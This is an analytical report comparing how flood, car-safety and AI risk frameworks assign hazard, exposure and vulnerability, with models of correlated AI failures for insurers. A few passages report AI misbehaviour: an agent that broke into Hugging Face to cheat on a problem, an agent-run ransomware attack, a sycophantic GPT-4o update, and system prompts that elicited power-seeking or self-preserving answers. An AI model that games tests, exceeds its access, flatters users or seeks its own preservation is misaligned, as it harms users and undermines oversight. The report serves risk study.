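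Sauer and colleagues used 12 hydrological models and four sets of historical weather data, in 46 combinations, to simulate the extent and depth of flooding in each year. They laid the floods over maps of assets and converted depth into damage with one curve for each continent. They then ran the model three times. In the first run, only the weather changed, while assets and vulnerability stayed at 1980 levels. In the second, assets changed too, and in the third, so did vulnerability. They subtracted the damage trend in each run from that in the next to get the contributions of exposure and vulnerability. This is the one-at-a-time attribution method described earlier.

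Worldwide, the damage added by growth in exposure roughly equaled the total increase in flood damage. Climate added a small amount that was not statistically significant, and a small fall in vulnerability offset it. Someone looking only at the raw trend would therefore have blamed the climate for losses that came mainly from putting more property in the path of floods.

However, the effects of changing hazard on damage largely cancelled out in the global average, because peak river flow had risen in some basins and fallen in others. When Sauer and colleagues grouped basins by the direction of that trend, climate had a significant upward effect on damage in the group with rising flows, comparable to the effects of exposure and vulnerability there. ISIpedia reports that climate was the largest driver in the South and South-East Asian basins where flows had risen.

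Flood damage to property built after 1980 on previously empty land counts towards exposure if the analyst holds assets at 1980 levels, but towards climate if the analyst holds them at 2010 levels. Sauer and colleagues tried both and found only minor differences in the climate estimate.

The vulnerability estimate is much weaker. No direct global measurements of vulnerability existed, so the study inferred it from the ratio of reported damage to the damage its model predicted from climate and exposure. Any error in the other inputs therefore distorts the vulnerability estimate. For instance, if insurers and governments missed many losses in the early 1980s, vulnerability would seem to rise afterwards as reporting improved. The study did find rising vulnerability in North America, and it gives both poor early data and misplaced trust in levees as possible explanations.

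The model also explained only part of the variation in reported damage, with the share above 80% in North America, just over 30% worldwide and 45.5% in the world's basins with rising flows. Sauer and colleagues interpreted results only where the model explained at least 20% of the variation, a fairly low bar, so the regional figures deserve some caution.

Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues (2025) used more detailed data in *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe*. They reconstructed 1,729 European floods between 1950 and 2020 and recalculated the damage with each of six drivers held at its 1950 level. Floods cost €71 billion in the study's final decade, almost twice the €37 billion of the 1950s, but losses as a share of GDP in the affected areas fell by about two-thirds.

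Over the whole period, regional GDP growth raised economic losses by 270% and long-term changes in climate raised them by 8%, while falling vulnerability reduced them by 63%. Together, GDP growth and falling vulnerability multiplied losses by roughly 3.7 × 0.37, or about 1.4.

The two studies also treat flood defences differently, so a reader comparing their vulnerability figures could easily misinterpret the difference. Sauer and colleagues held protection standards constant over time, so a dike built in 1995 would appear in their results as lower vulnerability. Paprotny and colleagues made protection a separate driver and found that better defences reduced losses further, on top of the fall in vulnerability. Their estimate understates the benefit of defences because they studied only floods that happened, not those that the defences prevented.

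### Rating a headlamp failure

When car engineers rate how dangerous a component is, they may already be counting the protection they plan to build around it. Part 3 of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, requires them to rate the danger before counting that protection. ISO has marked the current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), for revision.

A vehicle safety analyst starts with a malfunction in a particular driving situation and gives it three ratings. The consultancy Kugler Maag describes them as severity (how bad the possible injuries are), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether someone can still avert the injury). Exposure in this sense is closer to a frequency than to the value at stake, which is what the word means in a catastrophe model.

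In Kugler Maag's example, a car's headlamps go out on a dark, winding country road. Leaving such a road at speed could be fatal, so severity gets the highest rating, S3. Suppose cars spend between 1% and 10% of their driving time on roads like this. Exposure is then E3, on a scale that goes up to E4. Most drivers could probably brake safely, but some could not, so controllability is C2, where C3 is the hardest to control. These ratings are illustrative.

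A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must guard against the malfunction. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. If no rating is zero, the level depends only on their sum: 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. The headlamps score 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is ASIL B.

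ISO 26262 has analysts assess an item without its internal safety mechanisms, so that the rating measures the danger those mechanisms must deal with. Suppose the lighting system includes a backup circuit that switches on a second lamp. If analysts counted the backup, they might change controllability to C1, since the driver would hardly notice the failure, and the result would drop to ASIL A. Engineers could then build the backup itself to a weaker standard and rely on it to justify that standard. The driver's ability to brake still counts because it does not depend on the lighting system.

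The headlamps' Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) doesn't take into account how often they fail, because the requirements that follow from it are meant to limit failures. A low expected failure rate therefore can't be used to relax those requirements in advance.

An ASIL therefore does not describe the risk of the finished car. Two lighting systems can have the same rating even if one has an excellent backup and the other has none. Engineers need separate evidence that the backup works. The rating is also of little use for estimating losses, because it includes neither a failure rate nor the number of cars on the road.

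The result also depends on how narrowly the analyst defines the situation. Adding thick fog and an oncoming lorry to the dark country road could reduce exposure from E3 to E1. The total would then fall to 6, and the same headlamps on the same road would need no special safety measures. The standard therefore tells analysts not to define situations so narrowly that the ASIL drops, but they still have to judge when a definition is too narrow.

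## Where do published AI risk frameworks put each factor?

Unlike car safety, AI risk has no single standard that defines its terms, so the same fact about a system can count as hazard in one framework and vulnerability in another. Five factors come up repeatedly: what a model can do (capability), how widely people use it (breadth of deployment, or "reach" in EU texts), how far it acts without human direction (autonomy), what it tends to do (disposition), and the defences around it.

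### Does monitoring reduce exposure?

Hendrycks and Mazeika sort AI safety research using their notional equation, in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. They assign alignment research to hazard because it aims to remove dangerous tendencies such as dishonesty or power-seeking. They count robustness research, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, as reducing vulnerability. They count monitoring research, which looks for misuse and hidden or unexpected behaviour, as reducing exposure. A fourth area, systemic safety, deals with the organisations and society around AI and can reduce all three factors.

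Hendrycks and Mazeika treat monitoring as a way to reduce exposure. They define exposure as the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to a hazard, so an alarm that keeps the hazard away from people reduces it. Their example is anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour by a system. They say it reduces an operator's exposure and can also trigger a fail-safe, which is a different way of preventing harm. Their definition is looser than a catastrophe modeller's, under which a flood alarm doesn't reduce exposure because the houses stay where they are.

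An example with invented figures shows what monitoring does in catastrophe-model terms. An AI agent pays a firm's bills from an account that the firm keeps topped up to $1 million. Twice a year, the agent malfunctions and sends 10% of the available balance to the wrong people. The firm is considering three monitors.

| Monitor | Malfunctions a year | Balance available | Share lost | Expected annual loss |
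|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $1 million | 10% | $200,000 |
| Blocks half the malfunctions before money leaves | 1 | $1 million | 10% | $100,000 |
| Locks half the balance at the first warning sign | 2 | $500,000 | 10% | $100,000 |
| Stops each malfunction halfway through | 2 | $1 million | 5% | $100,000 |

All three monitors halve the expected loss, but in different ways. Locking the balance reduces exposure, blocking malfunctions lowers event frequency, and stopping malfunctions halfway lowers the share lost. The size of each loss may also matter to the firm, since blocking still allows an occasional $100,000 loss, while the other two cap each loss at $50,000. An analyst therefore has to know what a monitor does before assigning it to a component.

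Robustness is also hard to place. A model's resistance to malicious prompts makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't change how much a victim loses when one succeeds. Counting robustness as lower vulnerability makes sense if the model is the asset under attack, but where the same scheme covers alignment, the model is the hazard.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version of the equation that divides by the ability to cope. They note that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system, which would make the risk limitless. This version is unsuitable for calculating risk, because dividing by zero gives infinite risk however small the hazard, and an analyst whose damage function already allows for recovery would count recovery twice. The equation works better for explaining which part of the problem a research project addresses, which is largely how Hendrycks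 and Mazeika use it.

### One biased score, coded two ways

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, surveyed 16 frameworks from governments, companies and non-profits. None specified which risk factors it covered, so the researchers sorted each framework's questions by factor. They found that all 16 dealt with vulnerability and 15 with hazard and exposure. Only two touched on "mitigation risk", the risk that a safeguard creates or leaves behind.

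Those counts depend on how Xia and colleagues define the terms. They define exposure as the people, property and systems in the area a hazard affects. They treat a hazard as external to the AI system and a vulnerability as a weakness inside it.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the IPCC's components to legal risk and adds a fourth, "response", for measures that counteract the risk. Its example is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Poor training data is a hazard, and vulnerability includes the ethnicity, economic conditions and education of the people affected. Exposure is less clear. The example lists legal principles such as equality and the right to a defence, but in the method that follows, the exposed asset is the AI system and its applications.

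Suppose a developer trains such a tool on arrest records from heavily policed districts. The tool overstates the risk posed by people who live there, and judges who rely on it detain 200 defendants they would otherwise have released. The table shows one plausible way to code this incident under each scheme.

| Fact | Xia and colleagues | Ferrigno and colleagues | Catastrophe model |
|---|---|---|---|
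| Skewed training data | Vulnerability | Hazard | Hazard |
| Defendants whom the tool scores | Exposure | Exposure, through their rights | Exposure |
| Some defendants can't afford a good lawyer | No clear place | Vulnerability | Vulnerability |
| Judges sometimes overrule the score | Mitigation risk, if this fails | Response | Vulnerability |

An assessor who took a hazard score from Ferrigno and colleagues and a vulnerability score from Xia and colleagues would count the training data twice. Taking the hazard score from Xia and the vulnerability score from Ferrigno could leave it out, because Xia and colleagues look for hazards outside the system and Ferrigno and colleagues look for vulnerabilities in people. Two assessors might classify the training data differently even if both used the Xia scheme, since its definition of hazard also includes dangerous conditions "arising from AI systems".

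The Xia scheme has a more serious problem if anyone uses it to calculate a loss. Its exposure refers to the defendants and its vulnerability to the software, but a damage function has to describe the same asset whose value it multiplies. A weakness in the software affects how likely a wrong score is, not how badly a wrong score harms a defendant. The scheme's vulnerability is therefore closer to vulnerability in the homeland security formula, where the word means the probability that an attack succeeds. An analyst could use it that way, but would need a separate estimate of the harm to each defendant.

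Ferrigno and colleagues estimate risk from likelihood and severity. Likelihood depends on hazards and responses, while severity depends on the hazard's intensity, the exposed asset and vulnerability. Hazard therefore appears twice, which is fine if the first use covers how often something goes wrong and the second covers how strong the event is. It is more limiting that responses affect only likelihood. A fast appeal wouldn't make a wrong score less likely, but it might shorten a wrongful detention from six months to two weeks.

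Calling the AI system an exposed asset is easier to understand given the next step, a legal balancing test that weighs an application's benefits against its possible harm to decide whether it is suitable for use. The assessor is judging the application, so it makes sense to name it. In a loss estimate, though, the same label could lead someone to count the price of the software and leave out the 200 people in custody.

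### A chain of probabilities

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace estimate how likely a rare accident is by breaking it into steps and giving each step a probability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to general-purpose AI. Assessors look for hazards under four headings. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is its expertise in fields such as biology. Affordances are the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are the areas of life where harm occurs, which a catastrophe modeller would treat as exposure.

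For each heading, assessors raise one aspect of the system to its highest plausible level and hold the rest fixed. Some harms require several aspects at once, such as strong reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network, so the deeper versions of the assessment also consider combinations.

The four headings overlap on purpose, so that assessors are less likely to miss something. A phishing scenario with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring could appear under three of them, and adding up the entries would count that chance three times. The framework's report card avoids this by showing only the highest risk level among the scenarios. But it would show the same level for ten independent scenarios of equal likelihood and severity as for one, even though the chance that at least one of the ten occurs is about 1 in 100.

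To estimate how likely a scenario is, Wisakanto and colleagues give this simplified chain, with the vertical bar again meaning "given":

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

If the three probabilities are 50%, 2% and 10%, the chance of harm is 0.1%. In a catastrophe model, the first two would be part of event frequency. The third combines factors such as whether anyone is exposed, how easily they are harmed and whether a later defence works.

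The last probability must assume that the capability exists. Suppose an assessor lowers it to 5%, reasoning that half of all attempts would fail because the model may lack the skill. The 50% already includes that doubt, so the assessor has counted it twice. The result is 1 in 2,000, half the correct figure. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that one step may affect the probability of later ones, and tell assessors to account for this.

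They also ask how often the opportunity for each step arises. Breadth of deployment can affect this estimate, since more users means more chances for misuse. It can also affect the severity estimate when assessors base that on the number of people affected. Those are separate causal paths, so counting breadth in both estimates passes the test for double counting proposed earlier. Evidence about probabilities can include a model's likely incentives and how often human oversight fails, so dispositions and lack of review can affect the probability estimates too.

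Wisakanto and colleagues rate severity on its own six-level scale, with reference points such as deaths and economic damage. They call their severity and likelihood scales "intensity rubrics". A catastrophe modeller who entered one of these severity levels as hazard intensity would be predicting damage from a measure that already includes it.

### What EU texts count

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Its *Annex XIII* (2024) gives the European Commission seven criteria for designating such a model: the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power used in training, the types of input and output, evaluations of capability, reach among businesses, and the number of registered end-users. A model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in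 the EU.

This is the 2024 wording. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the package keeps the Act's basic approach and mainly changes deadlines and supervisors' powers.

Several of the seven criteria largely measure a model's capability. The evaluations test it directly, and parameters, data and computing power are inputs that tend to increase it. An official who treated a huge training run and high test scores as independent reasons for concern would count capability twice. No criterion covers a model's dispositions or how easily the people it affects could come to harm.

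Annex XIII also puts a model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it can access under evaluations of capability. This combines what a model can do with what it is permitted to do. Two copies of one model have the same ability, even if only one can use a bank's payment system. The distinction matters because the European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates a model. By contrast, the EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* lists autonomy and access to tools separately from capability.

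The Act is also unclear on whether broad deployment alone is enough for a model to count as posing systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, but recital 111 says a model should count if it has such capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. Both passages appear in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025).

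Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and argue that it creates risks of its own. For example, a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation might sway a few of its users. If millions of people use it, that could affect public debate, even if the model is far from the most advanced. They expect such risks to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but say they are "almost certainly materialising right now".

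The EU's most detailed list is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the AI Act. The Commission's page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. In September 2026, the page still carried the July 2025 version.

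The code divides sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities, and "affordances and other systemic risk sources". Propensities are what this report calls dispositions, and the code's ten examples include a tendency to hallucinate and collusion with other AI systems. The code treats the ability to operate autonomously as a capability and the degree of autonomy that human overseers allow as an affordance. It separates skill in using tools from access to them in the same way. This separation is clearer than Annex XIII, because a company can change permissions or oversight without retraining the model.

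The third list is much more mixed. It includes the number of users, the number and motivation of malicious actors, how easily someone could remove a model's guardrails, and the vulnerability of the environment around it, which a catastrophe modeller would divide among exposure, event frequency and vulnerability. The list also has separate entries for poor infrastructure security and vulnerability to model theft, although poor security is often why a model is vulnerable to theft. The overlap is harmless in a checklist, which is how the code uses the list, but a company that added up scores for every item would count poor security twice.

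### An insurance vendor's event families

In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a proposal published by CyberCube in 2026, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum sort AI losses into six "event families": legal exposure from a model's design, bad output, bad automated decisions, physical harm, attacks that exploit people or machines, and failures in the AI supply chain. They argue that no single type of insurance policy can cover all of these, a conclusion that would also widen the market for the cyber risk analytics CyberCube sells to insurers. They give no event frequencies, damage functions or modelled losses, so the proposal is closer to an outline for an event catalogue than to a catastrophe model.

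The families of bad output and bad automated decisions differ in how much autonomy the AI system has. In the first, a person chooses whether to act on the output, while in the second the system has authority to act. If a firm stopped reviewing its system's output, the same error would move from the first family to the second. An insurer that tracked only automated decisions would then see more events, and might wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

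Some examples show how hard the categories are to apply. Air Canada's chatbot offered a customer a bereavement refund that didn't exist, and the airline had to honour it. Laux and colleagues class this as an automated decision, but it would fit just as well under bad output. They put two incidents from July 2026 in different families even though an AI agent acted autonomously in both. In one, an agent under test at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on a problem, which they class as an automated decision. In the other, an agent carried out a ransomware attack from start to finish, which they class as adversarial exploitation. The difference seems to be whether a person had malicious intent.

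"Single points of failure", meaning services that many organisations depend on, account for breadth of deployment. Laux and colleagues note that an external scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's model Claude, but can't easily show what it uses Claude for. An insurer using such scans could therefore count the firms that a faulty model would affect without knowing how much each could lose.

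### Which differences matter?

An analyst can tell a real disagreement between two frameworks from a difference in wording by changing one fact and comparing the results. If both frameworks still give the same loss and support the same decision, the labels don't matter much. For example, moving skewed training data from hazard to vulnerability changes neither the loss nor the decision, as long as the analyst counts it once. Other differences reflect what each framework is for. A checklist benefits from overlap, while an insurer needs categories it can match to policies.

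The Ferrigno and Xia schemes differ in substance on whose vulnerability counts. If a court gave every defendant a good lawyer, the risk would be lower under the Ferrigno scheme, but the Xia scheme has no obvious place for the improvement. The answer to the question of breadth could also decide whether a popular but unremarkable model faces the Act's extra duties.

Defences cause the most trouble in calculations because they can be counted twice. Suppose a filter stops 90% of 100 attempted attacks. An evaluator who tests the model with the filter on will count the 10 that remain. If an assessor then applies the 90% reduction again as a "response", the estimate wrongly falls to one. Under the car safety standard, analysts avoid this by rating a malfunction before they count the system's own safety mechanisms. An AI framework could put defences in any component, provided it specifies whether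 the hazard estimate already includes them.

| Framework | Capability | Breadth of deployment | Autonomy | Dispositions | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Hazard, when abilities emerge unexpectedly | No set place | No set place | Hazard | Exposure (monitoring) or vulnerability (robustness) |
| Xia and colleagues | No set place | Exposure | No set place | Vulnerability, as an internal weakness | Their failures and side effects are a fourth factor |
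| Ferrigno and colleagues | No set place | No set place | No set place | Hazard, in the case of bias | Response, which lowers likelihood |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Hazard heading, then first step of the chain | Likelihood and severity | Capability (ability) or affordance (permission) | Likelihood | Likelihood |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Measured directly and through training inputs | Business users and end-users | Under capability, mixing ability and permission | Absent | Absent |
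| European Commission, Code of Practice | Capabilities | Affordances and other sources | Capabilities (ability) and affordances (permission, lack of review) | Propensities | Affordances and other sources |
| Laux and colleagues | No set place | Single points of failure | Separates two event families (permission, lack of review) | No set place | Left to questions for the policyholder |

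## Is breadth of deployment hazard or exposure?

Xia and colleagues count breadth of deployment as exposure, while Wisakanto and colleagues let it affect both likelihood and severity. A single label does not fully describe breadth of deployment, because wider use can raise losses in four ways.

Suppose an AI model processes invoices for 100 firms, and a year later for 400. It handles more invoices, so it has more chances to make a mistake, which raises event frequency. More money passes through it, which raises exposure. One fault can now disrupt 400 firms at once, which enlarges the footprint. Some firms may also have laid off the clerks who did this work, so they lose more when the model fails, which raises vulnerability.

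Event frequency and footprint both describe the hazard, so under the rule proposed earlier, breadth can enter all three components without double counting. Footprint and exposure are the easiest to confuse. All 400 firms belong to the exposure, but an event's footprint may include only some of them.

### More tasks, more failures

Let p be the probability that the model fails on one task. It succeeds on that task with probability 1 − p, and on all of n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

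P(at least one failure in n tasks) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses a failure probability of one in a million.

| Tasks | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 100 |

The model is equally reliable in every row. A loss estimate should use the expected number of failures, n × p (last column), because it keeps growing with the number of tasks, while the chance of at least one failure (middle column) levels off near 100%. An analyst who used the middle column as event frequency would treat 10 million and 100 million tasks as almost equally risky.

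The first row also shows why a test of 1,000 tasks would almost certainly miss this failure. Researchers can estimate some rare failures from fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample answers from an unsafe model and reweight them to match the model they are studying. With 500 samples, they can estimate harmful output probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt.

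In practice, p varies from task to task, and the formula becomes 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all tasks, so the result depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the set of prompts. New users can therefore change the average p as well as n. For example, if a model used by accountants is released to the general public, the new users will make different requests.

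### The worst of many outputs

The strongest gust in a century usually exceeds the strongest in a decade, even if the climate stays the same. Similarly, the worst output in 10 million tasks is usually worse than the worst in 10,000. Suppose one failure in 1,000 costs more than $1 million. A model that fails ten times a year would cause such a loss about once a century, and one that fails 1,000 times a year would cause one about every year, even though the distribution of intensity is the same for both. An analyst who raises event frequency to reflect heavier use, and then raises intensity because the worst incident on record has become worse, counts the extra use twice.

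In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the statistics of extremes to forecast behaviours that a small test would miss. Each query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that a single response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. Even a request that a model almost always refuses can have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. As the number of queries grows, the highest elicitation probability among them rises along a fairly predictable curve.

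On that curve, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If it shrinks by a third again, the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10⁻⁴, and a further third gives about 1 in 460 for 100,000.

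Jones and colleagues fitted the curve to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. For their main experiment, they generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

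A second experiment tested whether any of thousands of system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

An error of up to tenfold is tolerable for deciding whether a behaviour will appear, but far too large for setting a price. The forecasts also help to estimate the frequency of events rather than their intensity, because they don't measure how much harm a behaviour does. The most important limitation is that the test and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt and new users bring new tasks. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries a day.

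### When loss grows with the square of deployment

If N firms each give the model m tasks a year, each task fails with probability p, and each failure costs one firm an amount c, the expected annual loss is N × m × p × c, which doubles when the number of firms doubles.

The loss can grow faster if one firm's task can harm the others. Suppose a rare input crashes the provider's servers and interrupts the service for everyone. With more firms sending tasks, the crash comes sooner, and it also stops more firms when it comes:

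expected annual loss = (N × m × p) × (N × c) = N² × m × p × c

The next table compares this crash with two other causes of failure. Each affected firm loses $50,000, as in the earlier example of a shared defect. All the figures are invented.

| Cause of failure | Events a year, 100 firms | Events a year, 400 firms | Firms hit each time | Expected annual loss, 100 firms | Expected annual loss, 400 firms |
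|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes at each firm | 10 | 40 | One | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Faulty update from the provider | 0.1 | 0.1 | All | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Crash caused by a rare input | 0.1 | 0.4 | All | $500,000 | $8 million |

Expected loss grows with N² only when one firm's use of a model makes a loss at another firm more likely. Sharing a model does not by itself have this effect. For example, the provider in the second row ships faulty updates equally often however many customers it has, so expected loss grows in proportion to N.

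The first two rows have the same expected loss but would need very different reserves. With 400 firms, separate mistakes would cost between $1.4 million and $2.6 million in most years. A faulty update would cost nothing in about nine years out of ten and $20 million in the other.

The double-counting error described earlier also produced a square, but in the loss from a single event. Here, a crash that hits 400 firms costs $20 million, four times as much as one that hits 100. Crashes are also four times as frequent, which accounts for the other factor of four.

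Even a weak link between firms can make the expected loss grow faster than the number of firms. If a failure at one firm spreads to each other firm with probability r, it hits an average of 1 + r(N − 1) firms. With r at 1%, that is about two firms out of 100 or five out of 400. A fourfold expansion also means four times as many firms where a failure can start, so the expected loss rises about tenfold.

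The square does not continue indefinitely if the provider fixes the fault after the first crash. The expected loss for the year is then

[1 − (1 − p)^(N × m)] × N × c

Growth from 100 to 400 firms raises this loss about 14-fold, but growth from 10,000 to 40,000 raises it only fourfold, because a crash within the year was already almost certain. A gradual launch can also reduce the loss, since a fault that appears and gets fixed at 100 firms never reaches 400. The loss therefore grows with the square of the number of firms only under particular assumptions, which an analyst should check before using that rule.

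### Many firms, one upstream model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Even if the three companies split that share equally, two deployments picked at random would have the same provider at least a fifth of the time.

Because copies of a model share its dispositions, one change can affect all its users. Trout and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more agreeable. Many users found it sycophantic, and it sometimes reinforced users' delusions, so OpenAI reversed the update a week later. As with the faulty update in the table, the size of the user base affected how many people received the change but didn't cause it.

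Insurers currently limit such losses by excluding failures of upstream providers and by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found no product that covered the combined losses of many insured firms when one provider fails.

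Leung and colleagues argue that this kind of correlation differs from a hurricane's. A hurricane starts outside the insured system, and its severity rises with a measurable physical quantity. A flaw in a shared model, they say, has no outside trigger or obvious severity scale, and it simultaneously affects everyone who deployed the model.

The argument about severity is persuasive because nobody can fit a damage function without a measure of intensity. The lack of such a measure also hinders catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a measurement passes an agreed level, since the length of an outage may correspond poorly to insured losses.

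The argument about triggers is weaker, because a faulty update comes from outside the customer's firm, as a storm does, and Leung and colleagues accept that customers do not control their provider's behaviour. Their distinction works better for the crash in the table, because building more houses on a coast does not bring the next hurricane sooner.

A flaw also may not affect every user. Leung and colleagues give the example of an update that causes errors on one class of prompts, which would harm only the firms that send such prompts. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses. If a quarter of 400 firms do the affected task and half of those have a backup that works, the footprint is 50 firms.

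AI failures differ more clearly from natural catastrophes in their geography. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports the reinsurance broker's view that natural catastrophes have better-defined boundaries in place and time. An insurer can balance houses in Florida with houses in Japan, but firms in both places may use the same model. A footprint can still list firms by the software they depend on rather than by location, but the data are hard to get. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents rely on the same providers, cloud services or tools, so their own 80% figure is best treated as a rough guide.

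### Do different models fail together?

Using several suppliers may not be enough to avoid shared losses. The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen distinguish concentration, where firms depend on a common provider, from correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways. Their example of a shared dependency is a faulty security update, unrelated to AI, that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024 (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). Their research drew on 50 interviews and, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes, did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

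However, researchers have measured correlated errors on test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining errors.

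Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, looked at how often models are wrong at the same time. Nine models from seven families judged the logical relationship between two sentences in 1,000 cases. All nine were wrong in 51 cases, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between errors, φ, into an effective number of independent judges:

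effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

With nine judges (k = 9) and a correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise this number above 2.6.

Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model that used every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The exact gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small sample. But an insurer that used pairwise correlations to estimate the chance of a market-wide failure could underestimate it.

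Accuracy matters as well as diversity. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

shared error = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept the same 1% of claims. Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. At those correlations, the two models would both accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims, respectively. The measured rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% between them, and with another method it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.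 A firm that adds a second supplier with a higher error rate may therefore gain little protection.

In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked interviewees at random. Some of these shared rejections may be justified, since all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were probably a poor match for it.

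These studies give every model the same question. Firms using different models would be harmed together only if their models also encountered the same problem at about the same time, such as a new tax rule that all the models misread. The evidence is a good reason to let a footprint include customers of several providers, but it does not show how many.

### Losing the fallback

Suppose the invoice service stops for a day. A firm whose clerks can still do the work loses 2% of the value at stake, while a similar firm without clerks loses 10%. The outage and the value at stake are the same, so the firms differ in vulnerability.

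The number of users is a poor guide to this effect, because a firm can rely heavily on AI and still practise working without it. According to Cueto, Zurich advises firms to test whether they can keep critical activities running, override AI decisions or switch to an alternative. An insurer could use the results to help choose a damage function for each firm.

There is little evidence on the size of the effect. In *The Flattening*, a student essay for a risk prize, Hatmi (2026) argues that employees defer to AI even when it is wrong, so their mistakes coincide. That would weaken human judgement as a fallback, but the essay is about decision errors rather than outages. A better test would compare the losses of firms with and without a working fallback after outages of the same length.

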